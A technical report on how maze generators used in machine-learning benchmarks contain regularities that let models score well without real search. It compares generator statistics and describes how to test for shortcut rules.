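# How maze generators let models succeed without search, and how to test for it

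## What a maze test asks of a model

A maze test measures whether a machine-learning model can find its way through a maze it has not seen before. The researcher gives the model a maze with a marked start and goal, the model returns a path or a single move, and a program checks the answer. Mazes suit this purpose because computers can generate any number of them with little computation, and a textbook algorithm can find the correct answer to each. Researchers give these tests to both small networks they train from scratch and large commercial models.

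Researchers often take a high score on a maze test as evidence that a model has learned to search or plan. But every maze generator leaves regularities in the mazes it makes, and the model may be exploiting those instead.

### A small maze as a graph

The maze below has twelve cells, A to L. A line between two letters is an opening, and a gap is a wall. The start is A and the goal is L.

```
A   B---C---D
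|   |   |   |
E---F   G   H
    |       |
I---J---K   L
```

A maze drawn this way is a graph, with cells as vertices and openings as edges. Generators usually build the graph first and then render it as an image, as Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) do in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*.

A cell with exactly one open neighbour is a dead end. Here the dead ends are G, I, K, the start A and the goal L. A cell with three or four open neighbours is a junction, where a solver has to choose which way to go. The junctions here are C, F and J. The solution path runs A, E, F, B, C, D, H, L and takes seven moves. Two false branches leave this path. One goes from F to J, where it splits to I and K, and the other goes from C to G. Without walls, the shortest path would take five moves, so the detour ratio, the length of the solution path divided by that minimum,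 is 7/5, or 1.4.

This is a perfect maze, meaning it has no loops and exactly one path joins any two cells. In graph terms it is a spanning tree, which always has one fewer edge than vertices, so the twelve cells here have eleven openings between them. Removing any one wall creates a loop. Removing the wall between G and H opens a second route to the goal, through G instead of D, that is as long as the original. Removing the wall between K and L instead opens a shorter route, A, E, F, J, K, L, which takes five moves. The original route is still legal, but it is no longer a correct answer to "find the shortest path".

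### What goes in, what comes out, and what counts as right

In one common format, the model receives an image and returns a path. Schwarzschild and colleagues mark the start in red and the goal in green, and the model labels every pixel as on or off the path. Walls take up squares of their own in these images, so a 3×3 graph becomes a "5×5" maze, and a "9×9" maze has only 25 cells in the sense used above. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, use the same kind of task and score an answer 1 for a valid path of minimal length and 0 for anything else. This strict scoring is sensible because an answer to the small maze that leaves out H gets eleven of the twelve cells right but does not reach the goal.

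Language models more often receive the maze as text and return a list of positions or moves. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a library that can write out every opening as a pair of coordinates, in random order by default. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) instead lists the wall cells, and the model replies with the coordinates of each step. Its worked example is a 3×3 grid with the start at (0,2) and the goal at (1,0). Even in a grid this small, two routes tie for shortest at three moves, one through (0,0) and one through (1,1).

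A test can also mix formats. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) shows general-purpose models an image of a maze and asks for moves as letters (U, D, L, R). Some of the mazes have no route to the goal. To get credit, a model must also report correctly whether the goal is reachable and how long the shortest path is.

Scoring rules differ more than the formats do. Take the small maze with the wall between G and H removed, and suppose that the dataset stores the route through D as its solution. Four possible answers then fare like this:

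| Answer | Must match the stored path | Any shortest path | Any legal route to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A E F B C D H L | right | right | right |
| A E F B C G H L | wrong | right | right |
| A E F J F B C D H L (enters a false branch and comes back) | wrong | wrong | right |
| A E F J K L (goes through the wall between K and L) | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Published tests use three different rules for marking a path correct. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) requires every token to match the reference path, and reports per-token accuracy separately. Knutson and colleagues accept only the shortest paths. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) accepts a plan of any length if every move goes from a free cell to an adjacent free cell and the last move ends at the goal.

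The two stricter rules agree in a perfect maze, since there is only one path. In a maze with loops, they can give very different results. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical 30×30 maze in the Maze-Hard benchmark has millions of shortest paths. Its evaluation accepts any of them, while evaluations of two earlier models accepted only the one in the dataset. That stored path is often arbitrary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, for example, that the solver in their library has no preference between paths of equal length. Listing the acceptable paths in advance only partly solves this, because there can be too many to list. Rodríguez Salgado's list stops at 50 paths per maze, but even an empty 5×5 grid has 70 shortest paths between opposite corners.

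The number of attempts matters as well. Lehnert and colleagues require an exact match when their training solutions come from a solver that breaks ties in a fixed way. When the solver breaks ties at random, they draw 64 answers per maze and count the maze as solved if any answer contains an optimal plan. If the draws were independent, a model with a 5% chance of success on each would pass about 96% of the time, so scores under this rule aren't comparable with scores from a single try.

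In a third format, the model gives only the next step instead of the whole path. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) give a model a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and ask it for the next vertex. Any vertex on a path to the goal counts as correct. The small maze becomes such a question if every opening points away from A and the start is F. The right answer is then B, and J is wrong. Although the answer is a single vertex, the model has to work out which branch reaches the goal before it outputs anything. A guess between two branches is right half the time, so the score means little unless it is compared with chance.

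This format comes with a useful measure of difficulty, the look-ahead: how many steps beyond a choice a solver must examine to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Saparov and colleagues define it as

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

where P is the path from start to goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths out of the start, which share nothing else with P. The minimum is there because a solver can stop as soon as it either reaches the goal or runs out of wrong branches. At F the goal is five steps away and the false branch ends after two, so the look-ahead is 2. At C it is 1.

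### Search and simple rules

Search, in the sense that matters here, is a procedure that examines alternative continuations and keeps or rejects them by what lies further on. Breadth-first search is the plainest case. It visits cells in order of their distance from the start and notes for each one which cell it came from. On the small maze it goes:

- distance 1: E
- distance 2: F
- distance 3: B and J
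- distance 4: C, I and K
- distance 5: D and G
- distance 6: H
- distance 7: L, the goal

At F the procedure follows both branches. The branch through J ends at distance 4 because I and K lead nowhere new, while the branch through B continues. Tracing the notes back from L gives the solution path.

A simple rule picks moves or cells from local or summary features, without examining alternative routes. One example is "at every junction, take the opening that brings you closer to the goal". At F, this rule selects J over B because, ignoring walls, J is two moves from the goal, L, and B is four. The path then continues to K and gets stuck there, because a wall separates K from L.

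A*, a standard search algorithm, also favours cells near the goal. It ranks each cell by the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves remaining. With the usual estimate, which ignores walls, it too tries J and K before B. But it keeps B on its list and returns to it when K leads nowhere. Although both procedures have the same preference, A* is a search because it can reject one continuation and take up another.

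Without the wall between K and L, the closer-to-the-goal rule reaches L in five moves, which is the shortest path. Breadth-first search returns the same path, so someone who saw only the two answers couldn't tell which procedure produced which.

Dead-end filling shows why the boundary between search and simple rules is disputed. This procedure closes every dead end except the start and goal, and repeats until none are left. On the original small maze, it closes G, I and K, which makes J a dead end, and then closes J, leaving only the solution path. It works on perfect mazes of any size. But if the wall between K and L is removed, it stops after closing G and I, leaving a ring of eight cells with no indication of which way round is shorter.

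This report treats dead-end filling as a simple rule because it relies on a local feature. It repeatedly counts open neighbours and never follows a route or compares two of them. There is still a case for calling it search, since it rejects J because of what lies behind it, and *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) lists it as a maze-solving strategy alongside breadth-first search, depth-first search and A*. Knutson and colleagues take "learning an algorithm" to mean learning a correct and interpretable one that scales to harder problems. Dead-end filling meets that standard only if the harder mazes are larger but have no loops. Breadth-first search has limits too, since it finds the shortest path only if all moves have equal weight. Whether dead-end filling is called search matters less than which procedure the model follows and on which class of mazes that procedure is right, both of which anyone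 can check.

### Shortcuts, and how a generator plants them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could separate the two by shape, location or the number of white pixels, and it learns location. It does very well on new pictures that keep the pattern, but no better than chance once stars and moons can appear anywhere.

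In one anecdote, rats learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had appeared to be using the colour of the walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

In maze solving, a shortcut is a rule that succeeds on the mazes a generator produces but fails on other valid mazes. Machine learning models are usually tested on examples they did not see in training. This catches a model that has memorised its training set, but it cannot catch a shortcut if the test mazes share the regularity that the shortcut depends on. They normally do in maze research, because the same generator makes both sets. Adding more mazes from that generator does not help, because they all have the same regularity.

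A maze generator can let a model succeed without search if a simpler rule works on every maze it produces. For example, dead-end filling always works on perfect mazes, so if a generator makes only perfect mazes, no number of test mazes from it can expose a model that relies on this rule.

A maze generator can also make a rule correct on most of its mazes. In the ordinary random graphs that Saparov and colleagues describe, the look-ahead is typically 1 or 2, so a rule that looks only that far ahead will usually be right. The rule does fail on some mazes in the test set, but too rarely for the failures to be noticeable in an average score.

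Finally, a generator can place the start and goal predictably. Knutson and colleagues point out that earlier work trained and tested maze models only on mazes whose start has a single open neighbour, so only one first move was ever possible. This is the maze version of the stars and moons example, and moving the start without changing the walls is enough to test for it.

This bears on claims that a model plans. Lehnert and colleagues, for example, present maze navigation as a planning task and describe their trained models as solving complex planning tasks. A good score under their rules shows that a model returns optimal plans for mazes like those it trained on. Claiming that the model finds those plans by weighing one route against another also requires evidence that no simple rule would have done as well. Geirhos and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, not crediting a model with a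 high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. They add that neural networks may well have such abilities, but that performance on a dataset does not establish them.

People care about the further claim, that the model searches, because this ability is supposed to carry over to other tasks. Saparov and colleagues chose their graph task because it is equivalent to finding a proof in a simple logic, where vertices become statements and edges become "if… then" rules. A model that searches should have some chance of handling both tasks, but not one that has only learned where a particular generator tends to put its dead ends. This is why Saparov and colleagues insist that the training graphs must make heuristics useless.

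People can also disagree about what counts as planning. Rodríguez Salgado describes models that copy the maze image into a text grid and then try out paths one by one in writing. This is search by the definition above, and it need not involve a shortcut. But Rodríguez Salgado does not call it visual planning, because people trace such a maze by eye and the models do not. Someone who reports that a model "plans" based on a maze score could therefore be wrong about the procedure, or could be right about it but use "plans" in a sense their readers would not.

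## Measure what each generator produces

Interpreting a maze score requires knowing what kind of mazes the generator makes. Part of this follows from how the program works. Most generators start with every wall closed and open walls until all cells belong to one connected maze, and the order in which they open the walls leaves a recognisable texture. The rest has to be measured from the finished mazes, because programs with the same name can differ, and because grid size and the placement of start and goal also affect the measurements.

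### The recursive backtracker

Schwarzschild and colleagues make their mazes with the recursive backtracker, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues use it in their library's example code. It works like this:

1. Pick a first cell at random.
2. If the current cell has unvisited neighbours, pick one of them at random, open the wall to it and move there.
3. If it has none, step back to the previous cell and return to step 2.
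4. Stop after stepping all the way back to the first cell with nothing left to visit.

The program carves a single corridor until it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours. A junction forms only when the program steps back to a cell that still has an unvisited neighbour. This doesn't happen often, because the corridor that left that cell earlier has usually reached the neighbour by another route. The neighbour stays unvisited only if older corridors cut it off. The maze therefore has few junctions, few dead ends and long, winding corridors.

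The program also never backs out of a cell that has an unvisited neighbour, so there are many mazes it cannot produce. One is the small maze with cells A to L, where G is a dead end that opens only to C and has walls towards F, H and K. Suppose the program reached G from C. It must already have visited F, H and K, or it would have continued from G into one of them. It cannot have backed out of any of them while G was unvisited, so all three would have to lie on the route from its first cell to G, but no route in that maze contains all three. The program cannot have started at G either, because it would have had to finish one side of the maze before beginning the other, and it would have removed the wall between K and L on the way.

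### Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms

Kruskal's algorithm goes through all the walls once in random order. It opens a wall if the cells on either side are not yet connected, and otherwise leaves it closed, since opening it would create a loop. Because the order is random, openings appear all over the grid, and small pieces of maze merge into larger ones. The algorithm doesn't keep extending one corridor, so the mazes have many junctions and short dead ends.

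The algorithm comes from a different problem, that of connecting all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. If every wall has a random weight, the minimal spanning tree is the set of openings that connects all the cells with the lowest total weight. *Minimal spanning trees at the percolation threshold* (Sweeney and Middleton, 2013) describes two ways to find it. Kruskal's algorithm merges small trees until only one remains. Prim's algorithm grows one tree from a single cell, each time opening the lowest-weight wall between the tree and a cell outside it.

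Given the same weights, Kruskal's algorithm and true Prim open exactly the same walls, though they look nothing alike while they run. Dobrin and Duxbury explain in *Minimum spanning trees on random networks* that only the order of the weights matters, and that growth from any starting cell leads to the same tree.

Many programs use a simplified Prim, which drops the weights and opens a random wall on the edge of the growing maze. This makes a different kind of maze. In true Prim, each wall keeps its weight, so the maze grows around a heavy wall and may come back to it from the other side much later, which produces detours. In the simplified version, every wall on the edge has the same chance of being opened at each step, so the maze spreads evenly in all directions. The route from any cell back to the first one is fairly direct, with many short stubs along it.

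*How to Generate Perfect Mazes?* (Bellot, Cautrès and colleagues, 2021) describes a third version of Prim's algorithm, which picks a random cell next to the maze instead of a random wall. A cell that touches the maze on three sides has three chances of being picked in the wall version but only one in the cell version, so gaps in the growing edge stay open longer. On 100×100 grids, the cell version raises the share of dead ends from about 32% to 36%.

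Differences between variants of Prim's algorithm may explain why published dead-end figures conflict. O'Reilly's *Dead Ends*, a page from Buck's book *Mazes for Programmers*, gives about 30% dead ends for two other algorithms and about one and a half times that for true Prim, which would be around 45%. Other measurements put true Prim at 30%, the same as Kruskal. If true Prim and Kruskal make the same mazes, the lower figure is expected. A program that assigned random weights to cells instead of walls would not be finding a minimal spanning tree, and could well give a different figure. A paper that says only "We used Prim's algorithm" therefore doesn't tell readers enough to know what the mazes look like.

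### Wilson's and the Aldous-Broder algorithms

The Aldous-Broder algorithm takes a random walk around the grid, ignoring walls. Whenever the walk enters a cell for the first time, the algorithm opens the wall the walk has just crossed. The walk stops once it has visited every cell. The algorithm is simple but slow, because the walk can wander for a long time before it reaches the last few cells.

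Wilson's algorithm is faster. It marks one cell as part of the maze, then starts a random walk from another cell and runs it until it hits the maze. Whenever the walk crosses its own track, the program erases the loop. The program then carves the remaining path and adds it to the maze. It repeats this from other cells outside the maze until none are left.

Both algorithms are uniform, meaning that every perfect maze on the grid is equally likely. The survey *Uniform random spanning trees* describes this as listing every spanning tree of a graph and picking one at random. Nobody could do this for a grid of useful size, since even a 3×3 grid whose opposite edges join up has 11,664 spanning trees.

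A uniform generator is equally likely to produce any perfect maze on a given grid, so its mazes look like most possible mazes, which have many short dead ends. The backtracker's long corridors are unusual, so a model trained only on backtracker mazes is trained on a small, atypical subset of perfect mazes.

### Binary tree and sidewinder

The binary tree algorithm is the simplest. For each cell, it opens either the wall above or the wall to the left, with equal probability. The top left cell opens neither. The other cells in the top row can only open left, and the others in the left column can only open up, so those two borders become long straight corridors.

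Every other cell therefore has exactly one opening that leads up or left, and anyone who keeps taking it reaches the top left corner without making a choice. Choices only arise when moving away from that corner. If the start is at the bottom right and the goal is at the top left, the solution is always as short as it would be without walls.

The same construction determines the share of dead ends. Away from the borders, a cell is a dead end if its right neighbour did not open left and the cell below did not open upward. These events are independent and each has probability 1/2, so a quarter of the cells are dead ends. Every dead end opens either upward or left, and the maze has no four-way junctions.

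The sidewinder goes along each row and opens the wall to the right of each cell with probability 1/2. When it leaves that wall closed, it picks a random cell from the run of connected cells it has just completed and opens the wall above it. The top row has nothing above it, so it becomes a single corridor. Each run has one way up, so a route towards the top never has to go back down a row, though it may wind from side to side. Away from the borders, the same kind of calculation as before gives a dead-end share of 5/8 − (ln 2)/2, or about 27.8%.

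### Typical figures for 100×100 mazes

The table below gives typical figures for perfect mazes of 100×100 cells with the start and goal in opposite corners. It includes two more generators. Hunt and kill carves like the backtracker, but when it gets stuck, it scans the grid for an unvisited cell next to the maze and resumes there. Recursive division starts with no walls, draws a wall right across the grid, leaving one gap, and repeats this in each half.

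| Generator | Dead ends | Cells on the solution path | Detour ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive backtracker | 10% | 19.0% | 9.6 |
| Hunt and kill | 11% | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| Recursive division | 23% | 7.2% | 3.6 |
| Binary tree | 25% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Sidewinder | 27% | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| Wilson, Aldous-Broder | 29% | 4.5% | 2.3 |
| Kruskal, true Prim | 30% | 4.1% | 2.1 |
| Simplified Prim | 32% | 2.3% | 1.2 |

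The detour ratios follow from the solution shares. Without walls, the shortest route between opposite corners has 199 cells, or 198 moves. A backtracker solution that covers 19% of 10,000 cells has 1,900 cells, or 1,899 moves, so its detour ratio is 1,899/198, or about 9.6.

A ratio near 1 means the solution path leads steadily toward the goal, and a high ratio means much of the path leads elsewhere. This matters for any rule that uses the goal's direction.

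The low ratio for simplified Prim is partly due to placing the start and goal in opposite corners. This generator makes direct routes to its first cell, and in an empty grid every cell lies on some shortest route between opposite corners. The solution can therefore run towards the first cell and then on to the goal without becoming much longer. The path between two cells on the same side of the first cell may be far less direct.

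The figures also don't carry over to other ways of choosing endpoints. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' library picks two cells at random by default. Without walls, two random cells on a 100×100 grid are about 67 moves apart on average, a third of the distance between opposite corners.

### Counting branches by counting dead ends

In a perfect maze, the number of dead ends fixes the amount of branching. To see this, write n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ for the numbers of cells with one, two, three and four open neighbours, and N for the total number of cells:

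n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ = N

A perfect maze has N − 1 openings. Each opening belongs to two cells, so adding up the open neighbours of all cells gives twice that number:

n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ + 4n₄ = 2N − 2

Subtracting twice the first line from the second leaves −n₁ + n₃ + 2n₄ = −2, which rearranges to

n₁ = 2 + n₃ + 2n₄

The number of dead ends equals 2 plus the number of three-way junctions plus twice the number of four-way junctions. The small maze fits this formula, with five dead ends and three three-way junctions.

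No generator of perfect mazes can add junctions without adding dead ends. A corridor with no junctions has two ends, every three-way junction adds one more, and every four-way junction adds two. In a backtracker maze, 10% of the cells are dead ends, so at most 10% are junctions and at least 80% are corridor, where a solver that doesn't turn round has only one way to go. Most steps are therefore easy for a model that predicts the path one cell at a time, and its accuracy per step can be high even if it guesses at every junction.

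The formula also gives the average length of a passage. If each stretch between two dead ends or junctions counts as one passage, a 100×100 backtracker maze has about 2,000 passages containing 8,000 corridor cells, an average of four per passage. In a Wilson maze, the average is below one cell.

However, the formula doesn't give the junctions' locations. Two mazes with equal counts can differ widely in how many junctions lie on the solution path and how far the false branches extend, so those need measuring separately.

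### Why Wilson and Kruskal mazes look alike

For uniform mazes, mathematicians have worked out some of these numbers exactly. Burton and Pemantle, in *Local Characteristics, Entropy and Limit Theorems for Spanning Trees and Domino Tilings*, calculate the probability that a given cell of an infinite square grid is a dead end in a uniform spanning tree:

8/π² − 16/π³ = (8/π²)(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.2945

They also find that a cell has all four walls open with probability (4/π − 1)(2/π − 1)², or about 3.6%. In a large maze, the constant 2 in the tree identity is negligible per cell, so three-way junctions make up 29.5% − 2 × 3.6%, or about 22%, of cells, and corridor cells make up the remaining 45%. The 29% in the table agrees with the 29.5% figure.

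This figure holds for uniform spanning trees on the square grid, but not on every graph. *The local limit of the uniform spanning tree on dense graphs* (Hladký, Nachmias and Tran, 2017) proves that the share of dead ends is at least 1/e, about 37%, in graphs where nearly every vertex has a number of neighbours proportional to the size of the graph. Small grids also deviate from the figure. In the 3×3 grid with opposite edges joined, a given cell is a dead end in 4,704 of the 11,664 trees, or 40%. Checking a Wilson generator against the exact value therefore requires a large grid.

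Theory also predicts how long the solutions are. In Wilson's algorithm, the choice of first cell and of where the walks begin doesn't affect how likely each maze is. We can therefore assume that the program marked the goal first and began its first walk at the start, which makes the solution path a random walk with its loops erased. Masson (2008), in *The growth exponent for planar loop-erased random walk*, gives a new proof of Kenyon's result that the length of such a path grows as the distance to the power 5/4. The detour ratio of a uniform maze therefore grows as the fourth root of the distance, so a grid ten times as wide has a ratio about 1.8 times as high with the same generator.

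The evidence on path length for Kruskal and true Prim comes from simulation. Dobrin and Duxbury measured paths on 2,000 random grids of 401×401 points and found that length grows as distance to the power 1.22 ± 0.01. Sweeney and Middleton later found an exponent of 1.216 ± 0.001. They used trees on the irregular clusters that form when a grid is only just connected from side to side, rather than trees that fill the whole grid, and they note that it is unclear whether this affects the exponent.

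Exponents of 1.25 and 1.22 are hard to tell apart on grids of ordinary size. Over a distance of 100 cells, the difference is a factor of about 1.15. In the table, Wilson solutions are 1.1 times as long as Kruskal solutions. Most tests use smaller mazes, where the gap is smaller still. Valmeekam and colleagues, for example, train on Wilson mazes with 15×15 cells. Scaling the table's ratios down to that size gives about 1.4 for both generators, although power laws like these are only approximate on small grids.

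The shares of dead ends are just as close, at 29.5% and about 30%. Bellot and colleagues found the same resemblance when they generated 1,000 mazes of 40×40 cells with each algorithm and counted the stretches of wall that a person can ignore when scanning the maze. The average was 822 for Wilson, 824 for Aldous-Broder and 845 for Kruskal, against 635 for the backtracker. *Scaling Limits for Minimal and Random Spanning Trees in Two Dimensions* proves that both kinds of tree share certain large-scale features as the grid becomes finer, including paths so rough that their dimension exceeds one.

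Still, Kruskal's algorithm is not uniform, as a grid of two rows and three columns shows. This grid has seven walls that could open, including the middle wall, which its two square loops share. It has 15 perfect mazes, and the middle wall is open in 9 of them, so a uniform generator opens it 60% of the time. Kruskal's algorithm leaves it closed only when it comes last among the four walls of the left square or last among the four of the right square. That has probability 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/7 = 5/14, so the algorithm opens the middle wall 9/14 of the time, or about 64%.

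Testing a model trained on Wilson mazes with Kruskal mazes is therefore a weak check of whether it generalises, because nearly every statistic a shortcut might depend on stays the same. Testing it with backtracker mazes is a stronger check, because the frequency of dead ends changes by a factor of three and the detour ratio by a factor of four.

### Are the backtracker's false branches long or short?

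People who write about maze generation usually say that the backtracker makes few but long dead ends. Bellot and colleagues, however, write that mazes with very long solutions, such as the backtracker's, have only short dead ends. They think this makes the mazes dull, because the player follows an almost obvious path.

Both descriptions can be right, because they refer to different things. The first compares passages anywhere in the maze with those of other generators. The backtracker's passages are indeed long by that comparison, averaging four corridor cells each, against less than one in a Wilson maze.

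Bellot and colleagues study what a solver meets on the way from start to goal, and they put the start and goal at the ends of the longest path in the maze. This choice matters a lot for the backtracker. O'Reilly's *Longest Path*, another page from Buck's book, reports that the longest path covers on average half of all cells in a backtracker maze, but less than a tenth in a simplified Prim maze.

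By a rough estimate, using a maze's longest path as the solution instead of a corner-to-corner path makes the average false branch about four times smaller, even though the walls are the same. By the tree identity, a backtracker maze has about one extra opening for every nine cells that are not dead ends. If the solution path is typical in this respect, a corner-to-corner solution of 1,900 cells has about 210 false branches, which share the other 8,100 cells and average about 38 cells each. A longest path of 5,000 cells has about 550 false branches, which share the other 5,000 cells and average about nine cells each.

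Choosing the longest path also limits how deep the false branches can be. A branch that leaves the path ten moves from one end can be at most ten moves deep, because a deeper branch would have made a longer path possible.

These averages don't measure how unequal the branches are, and a few large ones could hold most of the cells. A test report should therefore give both the mean and the spread of branch sizes, calculated for the start and goal positions the test uses.

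### Generators that make loops

One way to add loops is percolation, which starts from a perfect maze and opens each remaining wall with a fixed probability p. A perfect maze on an n×n grid has (n − 1)² walls between neighbouring cells, and opening each one adds one independent loop. A 10×10 maze therefore gains about 8 loops on average at p = 0.1 and about 32 at p = 0.4.

Percolation also removes dead ends. A dead end away from the border has three closed walls, and it stays a dead end only if all three remain closed, which has probability (1 − p)³. This means 73% of these dead ends remain at p = 0.1 and 22% at p = 0.4. A backtracker maze starts with few dead ends, so at p = 0.4 about 2% of its cells are still dead ends.

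In a connected maze with c independent loops, the tree identity becomes n₁ = 2 − 2c + n₃ + 2n₄. Such a maze can have junctions without matching dead ends, so the number of dead ends no longer measures branching.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also offer percolation that doesn't start from an existing maze. Each possible opening exists with probability p, so the cells may not all connect. At low p, the grid consists of small separate clusters. Their library picks the start and goal from the same cluster, so every maze has a solution, but solutions in small clusters must be short.

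The generator from the Searchformer work of Lehnert and colleagues turns whole cells into walls. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, who reimplemented it, the generator draws a wall density between 30% and 50%, turns that share of the cells into walls at random, and picks a start and a goal. It then runs A* and rejects any maze that has no solution, is trivial or duplicates another.

Before any mazes are rejected, the mix of dead ends and junctions follows from simple probability, because each neighbour of a free cell is free or blocked almost independently of the others. At 30% walls, about 8% of the free cells away from the border are dead ends, with exactly one free neighbour, and about 65% are junctions, with three or four. The grid is mostly open ground with obstacles, and many routes tie for shortest. At 50% walls, 25% of the free cells are dead ends, 31% are junctions and 6% have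 no free neighbour.

Those last numbers are close to the ones for a Wilson maze, which has about 29% dead ends and 26% junctions. But these grids are broken into pieces, whereas a Wilson maze is fully connected. On a large grid, free cells form a cluster that reaches from side to side only if they make up at least about 59% of all cells. In the upper half of the density range, they make up less than that. A start and goal are then unlikely to connect unless they are close together, so the rejection step favours short solutions. If the program also draws a new density after each rejection, the finished dataset will contain a larger share of open grids than the stated range suggests.

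The drunkard's walk, which Valmeekam and colleagues use to test models trained on other mazes, begins with solid wall. A random walk clears every cell it enters until it has cleared a set number or share of cells. All the cleared cells are connected because a single walk cleared them. The walk keeps returning to where it has been, which widens corridors into chambers and joins them into loops. The result looks more like a cave than a maze, and the open chambers again produce many shortest paths between the same two cells.

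### What to report for a test set

Bellot and colleagues list the statistics Buck proposed for comparing mazes: the numbers of turns, straight cells, three-way junctions, four-way junctions and dead ends, and the path length. These are a good start, but they describe the maze more than the task. For a test of search, the false branches, start and goal also matter. The table below gives a fuller list, with values for the small maze from A to L so that readers can check their own measuring scripts.

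| Statistic | Value for the small maze |
|---|---|
| Cells and openings | 12 and 11 |
| Independent loops | 0 |
| Dead ends, corridor cells, three-way and four-way junctions | 5, 4, 3 and 0 |
| Straight corridor cells and turns | 1 and 3 |
| Horizontal and vertical openings, out of those possible | 5 of 9 and 6 of 8 |
| Length of the solution path | 7 moves |
| Detour ratio | 1.4 |
| Number of shortest paths | 1 |
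| Junctions on the solution path | 2 (F and C) |
| Size and depth of each false branch | 3 cells and 2 moves (at F); 1 cell and 1 move (at C) |
| Look-ahead at each of these junctions | 2 and 1 |
| Open neighbours of the start and of the goal | 1 and 1 |

The number of loops is the number of openings, minus the number of cells, plus the number of connected pieces. Comparing the numbers of horizontal and vertical openings reveals some kinds of bias, but it would miss the bias of the binary tree generator, which treats both alike. Every dead end in its mazes opens up or left, so counting dead ends by the direction in which they open reveals the bias.

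The report should give each of these measures as a distribution over the whole test set. An average solution length of 30 moves could describe a set in which every maze needs about 30 moves, or one in which most need 10 and a few need 100. The same score should be interpreted differently in these two cases. The report should also name the generator and its settings, and give the number of mazes the program rejected and the reasons.

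Scripts should take their counts from the maze's graph, not its image. Valmeekam and colleagues place their 15×15 Wilson mazes in a 30×30 grid, where walls and openings occupy their own squares. The 225 cells and 224 openings make 449 free squares, and every opening looks like a corridor cell. The number of dead ends stays the same, but their share falls by about half, so a Wilson maze measured this way could be mistaken for something closer to a backtracker maze.

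The maze-dataset library does much of this work. The user specifies the number of mazes, their size, the generator and its settings, and a random seed. *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for the backtracker, Wilson, Kruskal, recursive division, and percolation with or without a maze underneath. The library can also make restricted backtracker mazes, such as mazes with no forks or a limited number of cells. All generators return mazes in the same format (understanding-search, *docs for maze-dataset v1.3.2*), so one measuring script works for all of them.

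That format makes the cell counts easy. The library stores a maze as an array A of zeros and ones, in which A[0, i, j] records whether cell (i, j) opens downwards and A[1, i, j] whether it opens to the right. The number of open neighbours of a cell is then

A[0, i, j] + A[0, i−1, j] + A[1, i, j] + A[1, i, j−1]

with entries outside the grid counted as zero. The 2025 paper illustrates the format with a 3×3 maze that has eight openings. The formula gives three dead ends, five corridor cells and one three-way junction for it, in agreement with the tree identity.

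The library also saves the generator's settings in the same file as the mazes, so someone who receives the dataset later can find out how it was made, which they couldn't do from an image dataset alone. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider this essential for studying what happens when the test mazes differ from the training mazes, and they know of no other package that does it reliably.

Built-in filters can remove duplicate mazes, mazes whose solution is too short, and mazes whose start and goal are too close together. Users can also add their own filters. Every filter changes the distribution, so the measurements should come after filtering. Generation can also fail under some settings. For example, if the user requires both the start and the goal to be dead ends and adds many loops, a maze may have no suitable pair of cells. The library includes a formula, fitted to test runs, that estimates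 how often a given configuration will succeed.

Speed may also influence the choice of generator. In the 2025 timings, on grids more than 32 cells wide, Wilson took about 4 seconds per maze on average, the backtracker 0.13 seconds and Kruskal 0.06 seconds. Kruskal is therefore a reasonable substitute when someone needs a very large number of Wilson-like mazes but does not need exactly uniform sampling.

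## Run simple rules on the test mazes first

Before crediting a model with search, a tester should run a few simple rules on the same mazes and score them the same way. Each rule takes only a few lines of code, and a model can match its score without comparing routes.

The rules should run on the test mazes themselves, since filters and the choice of start and goal can change the result. They should also run in both directions, because a model that sees the whole maze can work back from the goal, and some rules are always right in one direction and nearly always wrong in the other. The program also needs fixed instructions for ties and for getting stuck, because it becomes a search if it can back up and try another branch whenever it fails.

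### Taking a fixed direction

The simplest rule is to move in whichever of two chosen directions is open. In the binary tree mazes described earlier, moving up or left always leads to the upper left corner, however large the grid.

The easy corner depends on the program. The version in *Mazes for Programmers* (Buck, 2015) opens each cell to the north or east, so its easy corner is the upper right. A tester who doesn't know which version made the mazes should try all four pairs of a vertical and a horizontal direction.

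The rule solves binary tree mazes for any start and goal if it is run once from each. Both trails lead to the easy corner, so they must meet. The solution path follows the start's trail to the first cell the two trails share, then the goal's trail in reverse from that cell to the goal.

Sidewinder mazes have a similar rule. The solver moves along the current run to its one upward opening and goes up. Once in the top row, it moves along the row to the goal, if the goal is there. The solver has to determine which side the opening is on, but a run is only about two cells long on average.

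Generators that treat all directions alike, such as Wilson's algorithm, don't produce the directional bias this rule relies on. A solver that only moves up or left in a Wilson maze soon reaches a cell where both directions are blocked.

### Moving toward the goal

Under this rule, the solver moves to the open neighbour closest to the goal, measured as if there were no walls, but never back to the cell it just came from. It breaks ties at random and gives up at a dead end or at a cell it has already visited. In a corridor, its only option is to keep going.

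The rule of moving toward the goal is always right on a grid without walls. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) includes such grids, called free-space problems, among its tests for models trained only on Wilson mazes. A model can pass that test by following the rule. The rule is also always right in a binary tree maze whose goal is in the easy corner, because the one opening that leads up or left is also the one that leads closer to the goal.

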